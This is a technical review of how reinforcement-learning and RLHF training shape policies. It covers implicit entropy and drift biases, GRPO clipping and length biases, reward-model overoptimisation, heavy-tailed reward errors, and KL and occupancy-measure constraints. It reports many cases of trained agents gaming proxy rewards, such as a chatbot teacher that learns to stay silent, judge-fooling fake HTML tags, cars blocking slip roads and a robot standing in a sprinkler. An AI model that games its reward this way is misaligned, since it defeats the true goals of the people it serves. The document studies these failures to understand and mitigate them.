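A policy that starts with all its weights at zero typically chooses every action with equal probability. With k actions, a later policy's divergence from that starting point is ln k minus its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The nearest optimal policy is therefore the one with the highest entropy, which chooses each of the best actions equally often.

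Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, proved that a simple algorithm stays within a fixed distance of this policy. The algorithm trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It has no bonus for randomness and no forced exploration. With high probability, the divergence between the highest-entropy optimal policy and the current policy never exceeds

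ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

at any point in training. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The proof assumes that rewards and average next states are linear functions of the current state and action, and that the algorithm uses particular step sizes.

The bound is loose. With four actions and γ = 0.5, it is about 5.4 nats. In a task with one state and two equally good actions, this would still allow the probability of one of them to fall to about five in a million. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound exceeds 10,000 nats. The theorem guarantees that every equally good action keeps some probability, but not that the probabilities are equal. High entropy also doesn't make a policy cautious. If there were a vase in the way on one of three equally fast routes, a robot that chose evenly among them would break it in a third of its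 runs.

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how a trained controller behaves in situations it was not trained on. In their model, the state x of a machine is a list of numbers, and the controller applies a force Kx, where K is a table of adjustable weights that starts at zero. The next state is Ax + BKx, where A describes how the machine moves by itself and B how the force affects it. The controller is trained to bring the state to zero from a few starting states, with no penalty for using force. Infinitely many controllers do this perfectly from those starting states but behave differently from others.

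If a state is orthogonal to every state the machine encountered during training, the trained controller applies no force to it. A weight that never receives a gradient keeps its initial value, and the controller likewise keeps its starting policy in such a state. Here that policy is to do nothing, so the controller fails to correct a disturbance that it should.

The result changes when the machine passes through other states during training. Suppose the state has two components, and the machine swaps them at each step when no force is applied. Training always starts from (1, 0). A perfect controller cancels this state in one step and never meets (0, 1), so its response to (0, 1) does not affect the final score. But the untrained machine moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so training adjusts the response to both. With runs of two steps and the learning rate that Razin and colleagues analyse, the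 controller cancels all of (1, 0) and half of (0, 1). With runs of ten steps, it cancels five-sixths of (0, 1).

The controller with the smallest weights would apply no force at (0, 1), so policy gradient doesn't find the minimum-norm solution even in this linear problem. Like the third weight of the ReLU neuron that Vardi and Shamir studied, the response to (0, 1) moved because it affected the score early in training, but here the movement was useful. Razin and colleagues found similar extrapolation in experiments with non-linear systems and neural-network controllers. In their theory, whether an unspecified response keeps its default depends on which states the policy visited while it was still learning.

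### Drift without a direction

These results mostly describe training with exact or nearly exact averages. Real training estimates each update from a limited random sample of outputs, and the sampling noise can move a flat variable even if the average update is zero.

Suppose a chatbot opens its answers with either "Hello" or "Hi". It has one score θ for this choice and says "Hello" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The greeting has no effect on whether the answer is correct. After each answer, training changes θ by

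α (r − b)(v − p)

where α is the step size, r is the reward, b is the average reward, and v is 1 for "Hello" and 0 for "Hi". The greeting and the reward are independent, so the average change is zero. But when a correct answer happens to begin with "Hello", the update makes "Hello" more likely.

Suppose α is 0.1, half the answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and p starts at 0.5. Each answer then moves θ up or down by about 0.025. The typical total of these random steps grows with the square root of their number, so after 1,600 answers θ has typically moved by about 0.025 × 40 = 1. The chatbot then says "Hello" about 73 per cent of the time if θ rose, or 27 per cent if it fell. The steps typically shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so a policy that comes to strongly favour one greeting tends to keep favouring it for a long time. A strong preference can therefore develop even though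 neither greeting earns more reward.

Averaging each update over 100 answers makes the typical step ten times smaller. A smaller α also reduces the drift, even if training needs proportionally more steps. A KL penalty pulls p back towards its starting value. The drift stops if every answer earns the same reward, because r − b is then always zero. In a real network, the greeting shares its weights with other behaviour, so learning something else can change the greeting too.

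### When the algorithm itself pushes

Researchers can use random rewards to study what a training algorithm does without guidance. If a coin toss determines the reward, no behaviour earns more than any other on average, so any consistent change must come from the algorithm or from the model's initial tendencies.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding *incorrect* answers raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only the format of an answer by 13.8. On Olmo2-7B, a model from another developer, only rewarding correct answers gave a significant gain.

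A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm compares the current probability of each piece of text with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the limit on this ratio is 20 per cent either way, then once a probability has risen by more than that, GRPO ignores signals to raise it further but still applies signals to lower it. The reverse holds after a fall of more than 20 per cent.

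Clipping affects common and rare choices differently. A choice with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, after which random rewards can only push it down. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit, after which random rewards can only push it up. Clipping therefore tends to make common habits more common. Some of the habits Qwen had from its earlier training apparently also helped it solve problems.

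Other researchers doubt that the model reasoned any better. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, the leaking of test problems into a model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of such models and concludes that misleading rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems from outside the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math and finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy instead of drawing on any information in the reward.

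These objections weaken the case that random rewards teach mathematics, but the finding about flat variables largely stands. Training changed the model's behaviour substantially even though the reward did not favour the change. A policy can also become extreme while staying close, in one sense, to its starting habits, if training turns something it usually does into something it always does.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in models with known training data. The researchers trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one way of writing solutions from the mixture and suppressed the others. If one dataset's way of writing solutions leads to correct answers more often, training favours it for the same reason it favoured the careless robot.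 If several ways work equally well, clipping or the plain policy gradient can still favour the most common one.

Answer length is the clearest example of how a detail of the algorithm can act like a hidden reward. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers are correct and two are wrong, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. GRPO then divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token (piece of text) in a wrong answer of 200 tokens receives a penalty of 0.005, but each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens receives only 0.0005. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones.

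The reward does not include length, and the bias comes entirely from the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this bias may partly explain why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave longer and longer answers during training. Several open-source versions of PPO use the same division, and did so before GRPO existed. Dividing by a constant instead removes the bias, and Shenfeld and colleagues used a loss corrected in this way for their language models. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) confirms part of the mechanism in a related training method, where models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models that learned only from correct ones.

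The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in a single GRPO step, so the bias has little influence there. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Longer reasoning may also help a model solve hard problems, in which case some of the growth in length increases the reward.

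A reward can also make answers shorter. Mittal and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for answers to which its original version assigned high probability. Short texts tend to be more probable because they contain fewer choices, and training became unstable. The model's MATH-500 score peaked at 63.5 per cent but ended at 19.6 per cent. When the researchers left the end-of-answer marker out of the calculation, the final score was 60.0 per cent.

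These biases make it harder to find the cause of a change by repeating the training with different random seeds, because clipping and division by length can push a flat variable the same way in every run, just as a reward would. If answers grow longer in every run, a researcher can train again with the same reward but divide by a constant instead of by length. If answers still grow longer, division by length cannot be the only cause.

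## Why can a small error in the reward become a large error in behaviour?

Developers who train a reward model, a network that scores outputs as people would, usually judge it by its accuracy on ordinary outputs. This can miss a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of a chatbot's answers has 10,000 features that don't affect its quality, such as whether the second sentence has an even number of words. Each feature is either +1 or −1. An ideal reward would give them all zero weight, but the learned reward happens to give each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01.

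If the chatbot sets the features at random, the errors mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 3, its correlation with the learned reward is 0.95. But a policy that can choose every feature can match each one to the sign of its weight, which adds 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to the reward. Testing random answers won't reveal the problem, since an error of even 10 turns up about once in 10²³ answers.

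None of these features affects the true reward. With the error included in the reward, fixing any one of them at its unrewarded value lowers the best possible score by 0.02. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy chooses the rewarded value of each feature with odds of exp(0.02/β) to 1. The table compares such policies with a starting policy that sets every feature at random.

| Penalty β | How often each feature has its rewarded value | Average error in the reward | KL divergence (nats) |
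|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 76 | 3,300 |
| None | 100% | 100 | 6,900 |

When β is 0.1, each feature on its own has changed little, but the average error is already ten standard deviations above its starting value.

These extremes are harmless if nobody cares about the features. But suppose that switching a feature to its rewarded value lowers the answer's true quality by 0.01. The learned reward includes this loss, but the error adds 0.02, so the reward still rises by 0.01. From a random start, about 5,000 features can be switched this way, and a perfect maximiser switches them all, lowering true quality by 50.

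Hao and Zhang studied an adversary that needs only small alterations because the weight vector is long, and they extended this result to very wide two-layer networks. In the chatbot example, the weight vector has a length of only 1, and the damage comes instead from the policy's freedom to change thousands of features.

A low average error therefore does not guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjustable measure of reward error that ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any answer. For the chatbot, the mean is 1 and the largest is 10,000.

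The analysis also depends on coverage, the sum over all answers of π(y)²/π₀(y), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and starting policies give answer y. Coverage is large when the new policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives. If the coverage is C and the mean squared error under the starting policy is E, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most √(C × E). With C = 4 and E = 1, the limit is 2. But if the starting policy gives 2^10,000 answers with equal probability and the new policy always gives the same one of them, the coverage is 2^10,000 and the limit is too large to be useful.

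### How rare are large errors?

A KL penalty discourages a policy from favouring rare outputs, so its effect depends on how rare the large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise, as in a normal distribution.

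For a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 takes a divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50 nats, as in the table. Now suppose the error has a heavy tail and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average reward by more than 10 by giving an answer with an error above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaving as before. If t is 1,000, one answer in 100 has such an error and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. If t is a million, only one answer in 100,000 does, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

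Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's gain in true value approaches zero as its divergence does.

Light-tailed errors lead to a much better result if they are independent of the true value. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by exp((V + X)/β), up to a constant, where V is the true value and X is the error. This factor equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so weakening the penalty raises V just as it would without any error. If V and X both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, setting β to 0.1 raises the average of each by 10, so half of the gain in proxy reward is real. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent,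 true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, because otherwise there is no optimum once β is small enough.

The same contrast appears without KL divergence, when someone keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to where it started. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed, the average keeps rising.

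Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the true value V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error has light tails and averages zero at every level of V, but only mediocre outputs can have large errors. Nearly all the outputs with the highest proxy rewards are therefore mediocre, and their average true value settles near 1 instead of growing without limit.

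Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have by scoring 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly bell-shaped, except that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on the random text. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would score highly. Llama was so unlikely to write the best text they found that using it in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

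This suggests that the errors in these models are light-tailed too, though a search cannot cover every possible text. Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that a dangerous policy exists. In the example where t is one million, the starting policy gives such an answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a policy that learns from its own outputs would be very unlikely to find one.

### When more reward makes things worse

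The best-known measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised for the proxies' scores, the gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

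They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-N, and

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10.

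Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence. This finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

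Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy reward can't explain why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that with such noise, the true reward would always be expected to rise by a fixed share of the rise in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent, so a policy that seeks out errors also acquires features that people dislike. The chatbot whose switches each lowered quality by 0.01 is a simple example of this.

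Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that with these methods the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

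Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the policy knows about them only through M comparisons. They prove that its gain in true reward is at most

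s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. Extra data raises it very slowly: leaving p aside, doubling the limit means going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though ln M itself fitted almost as well for that proxy (R² = 0.990). These experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. The theorem also explains only why true reward stops rising. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses an ideal proxy, for which a bigger KL budget never lowers true reward, so the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues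 saw must come from flaws in how real reward models learn.

### Answer length

The best-studied unintended preference in reward models is for longer answers. This is a separate effect from dividing by length inside GRPO, which can make answers longer even if the reward does not depend on length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on a set of conversations and 53 per cent on a set of technical questions.

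Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained on the learned reward. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers but won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptively.

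The preference for length is hard to remove because length also carries information about quality. On WebGPT, the standard reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Balancing the training data by length lowered the correlation to −0.13, but the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than chance.

More recent corrections have had mixed results. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction for length bias, applied to new kinds of text, raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 and made no significant difference in two others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models can favour, including exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length can shift optimisation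 pressure to correlated features, most likely expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), training with a length penalty produced answers that judges rated lower than those from training with no correction. Frequent checks with mild penalties raised the ratings, but rare checks with severe penalties barely changed them.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict such shifts. They retrained reward models to give higher or lower scores to headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training any policy on the new rewards, they sampled several answers to each question from the current policy. They predicted that each feature would change in proportion to its covariance, across answers to the same question,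 with the change in reward.

Across 36 comparisons, this covariance forecast explained 82 per cent of the changes in headers, list markers and length. A rival forecast, based on how much the reward fell when the researchers deleted a feature from an answer, explained 50 per cent. The difference came almost entirely from length, where the rival explained 7 per cent of the changes and the covariance forecast explained 84 per cent. None of the edits targeted length, but longer answers tend to contain more headers, so a reward for headers also favours long answers. Two further edits, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers, had to be analysed separately because length grew so much that 48 and 30 per cent of the answers reached the maximum after training.

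In the same experiments, however, the policy's use of formatting levelled off well short of the theoretical optimum after the researchers raised the reward for it, in runs with three strengths of KL penalty. Wang and colleagues could explain the gap by assuming that training acted like an extra KL penalty of about 0.0065, on top of the explicit penalties of 0.0025 to 0.01. In a later test, the estimated extra penalty was 0.0029 after a rise in the reward for formatting and zero after a cut. Whatever the cause, developers can't rely on this effect to limit changes in behaviour both when a reward rises and when it falls.

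### A small reward for a step along the way

A reward error can also be small compared with the main reward and still determine everything a policy does, because the policy can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state world, which one can picture as a robot taking in parcels.

A parcel arrives after an average wait of 100 minutes. The robot then spends a minute at the door, for a penalty of 1, and a minute carrying the parcel in, for a reward of 100. The next wait begins only after that, so the full cycle takes an average of 102 minutes and gives a net reward of 99, or about 0.97 a minute.

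Now suppose the designers reward the robot with 1 for each minute at the door, because going there is a useful step. This is a hundredth of the reward for the parcel. The full cycle earns 101 in 102 minutes, slightly less than 1 a minute, while standing at the door with the parcel outside earns exactly 1 a minute. A perfect maximiser therefore stays at the door forever and never takes in the parcel. By the true reward it loses 1 a minute, the worst possible result.

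Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their world whenever the proxy mixes a fixed share, however small, of a state's long-term value into its reward, if the main reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The world is this sensitive because the robot cannot collect the main reward often and can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only for what should come next.

Learning the reward from people's choices can cause the same mistake. Someone who prefers to see the robot at the door may be thinking of the parcel it is about to bring in, but standard methods assume that people judge only the rewards in the behaviour they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, such a method learns the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. Their theorem on severe harm covers only the three-state world, and they expect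 real learned rewards to mix reward and long-term value in less tidy ways.

### Steering towards flat maxima

If policies find their errors at sharp peaks in the proxy reward, training could avoid them by looking for flatter ground. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, they penalise the squared length of the gradient, so that training maximises

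J − γ |∇J|²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot.

The argument links flatness to accuracy. If the true reward never changes by more than a certain amount between two similar actions, a proxy that changes by much more than that must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs, so it avoids this kind of error. The proof assumes that actions are continuous, that the policy draws them from a bell curve of fixed width, that the proxy is smooth, and that the true reward changes gradually. The theory is only a guide for language models, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two text answers.

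Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions and had a GPT model compare their answers with reference answers. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, won 44.2 per cent of comparisons when trained without a penalty, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 59.2 per cent with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty also worked best at the two smaller sizes.

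The difference was greater when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. It reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the gradient penalty. A smaller model trained without a penalty produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. The gradient grew as this behaviour developed.

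Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could have maxima that are flat but wrong, though they found none in their experiments. The chatbot with 10,000 features has one. If its policy has a separate adjustable score for each feature, the gradient shrinks to zero as each feature becomes certain to have its rewarded value. The gradient penalty is then smallest at the extreme, so it doesn't keep the policy from going there. The method should therefore work better against a few sharp errors than against many small ones that add up.

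### Errors that help

Some reward errors leave training unaffected or even improve it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the policy-gradient rule, under which an output's score rises in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, over 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre output almost every time, and then improves very slowly because it rarely produces anything else. If an error in the reward function lowers the mediocre output's reward to −1, only the best output's score rises.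 Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

An error does little harm if the output's mistaken reward is still below the starting average, because training will generally move away from that output. Errors confined to outputs that are very unlikely at the start also make little difference, but only for a limited time. For the proof to hold, the starting probability of these outputs must be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. The chatbot's reward, however, has a small error on every answer, so training can start from common answers with features that the error slightly favours and move step by step to answers that the starting policy would never give.

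The theorems assume a simple policy, a single question and exact gradients, and the main one also assumes that training on one output does not directly affect the scores of others. Experiments with real language models gave the theorems some support. When a task had two requirements and one was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead a model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both sometimes taught it both. In some exceptions, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

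Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains in true reward with each reward model's accuracy at ranking answers. They devised an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. It usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

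## Does a small change in the policy mean a small change in the world?

A KL penalty can keep a trained policy close to its starting policy, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to stay close even without one. But KL divergence compares the probabilities of actions, not the consequences people care about, such as whether a vase breaks. A small enough divergence over a whole run does still limit how much the world can change.

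The limit comes from a result called Pinsker's inequality. Take any event that either happens or doesn't happen during a run, such as the vase breaking. If the two policies are K nats apart over the whole run, the probability of the event changes by at most

√(K/2)

With K = 0.02, the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A robot that used to break the vase in 5 per cent of runs will now break it in at most 15 per cent. The bound holds for every event, including those nobody thought of, and for both flat and coupled variables. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies it to language models, where it limits how much training can increase the frequency of wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts. The bound limits changes in how often events happen, but not how much those events matter. Kwa and colleagues showed that very rare outputs can dominate the average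 reward if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

### How small changes add up

The divergence over a run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the trained policy encounters. The environment follows the same rules under both policies, so it adds no divergence. If the policies differ by 0.02 nats at every step, they differ by 20 nats after 1,000 steps. The bound then allows a change of √10, or about 316 percentage points, although no probability can change by more than 100. The bound reaches that limit at 2 nats, which these policies reach after 100 steps.

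A small change in the policy can cause a large change in the world, though an empty bound alone doesn't prove this. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one step at a time, left or right. Its starting policy goes each way half the time, and its trained policy goes right 60 per cent of the time, a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the untrained robot is typically about 30 steps from where it began, while the trained one is about 200 steps to the right. If a vase stands 100 steps to the right, the untrained robot reaches it within those 1,000 steps in about one run in 600, and the trained robot does so in more than 99.9 per cent of runs.

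Now suppose the robot stands still and the same choice determines which of two identical sponges it uses. The divergence after 1,000 choices is again 20 nats, but the house ends up equally clean and the vase is safe. The robot's small biases add up in the corridor but not with the sponges, so the effect on the world depends on the environment as well as the divergence.

A policy can also use its whole divergence on a single event. If an event has probability q under the starting policy, making it certain takes at least ln(1/q) nats. With 20 nats, a policy can make an event that happened once in 485 million runs happen every time.

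*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of change in a language model. The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the starting policy for an agent playing a teacher and to write the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when those replies sounded more positive. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

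With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after that Mixtral assigned further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the rest. Another language model, comparing the conversations, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time.

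Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, which lowered the divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat ones. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token. These results come from only three runs at each budget.

### Constraining the states a policy visits

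*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a medical example of how small changes accumulate. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money on insulin. One trained policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each decision. Its action probabilities were therefore close to the starting policy's, yet typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

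Laidlaw and colleagues propose constraining the policy's occupancy measure instead. This is the share of time the policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In the corridor, the two robots have similar action probabilities but very different occupancy measures. Pinsker's inequality also applies to occupancy measures, so if two of them are 0.02 nats apart, the share of time spent in any set of states differs by at most 10 percentage points, however long the run.

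This protects the vase only if the state description includes the vase. A brief accident also takes up very little of a long run, so it barely counts toward the constraint unless the damage remains visible in later states.

Their preferred measure of distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages

μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1

over the new policy's time, where μ and μ₀ are the new and starting occupancy measures for state s and action a. It equals the coverage used earlier to bound reward errors, minus 1, with states and actions in place of answers. If the new policy visits a state a thousand times as often as the starting policy did, each visit adds 999 to the average, compared with only 6.9 for KL divergence.

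The theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r across the states and actions that the starting policy encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues measure gains in each reward in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee in general.

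They tested the idea in five environments where optimising the proxy does harm:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward penalised total commuting time. Trained cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
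- In the glucose simulator, the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward in the first four environments, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

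| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. The penalty on actions produced no real improvement over the starting policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators, whereas the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose simulator. The comparison uses the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have. But the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

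In the theory, the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), and r is also hard to know without the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework with robust optimisation, a way to find policies that do well even in the worst case the assumptions allow.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, constraining occupancy is the same as constraining actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. The true reward was 16.9 with χ² and 16.8 with KL, compared with 16.4 for the starting policy and 9.2 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of constraint to differ once developers trained language models to use tools and act over many turns.

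### When the starting policy is careless

In the pandemic simulator, even with the occupancy penalty, the policy performed far worse than one trained on the true reward. Staying close to a mediocre policy limits improvement as well as harm. As Moya and colleagues point out, the bound makes an error rare only if the starting policy rarely makes it. If a robot starts out breaking the vase in 40 per cent of runs, for example, a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees only that it will break the vase in 30 to 50 per cent.

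Training can also amplify carelessness that is already there. Moya and colleagues study a checker that gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and to some wrong ones. The reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, so it leaves the share of errors among them unspecified. In one of their simulated tasks, a feature averages +1 in accepted errors, −1 in correct answers and −0.5 in rejected answers. If a share q of the accepted answers are errors, the feature averages 2q − 1 among accepted answers. Training initially favours the feature when this average is above the −0.5 for rejected answers, which happens when q is above 0.25.

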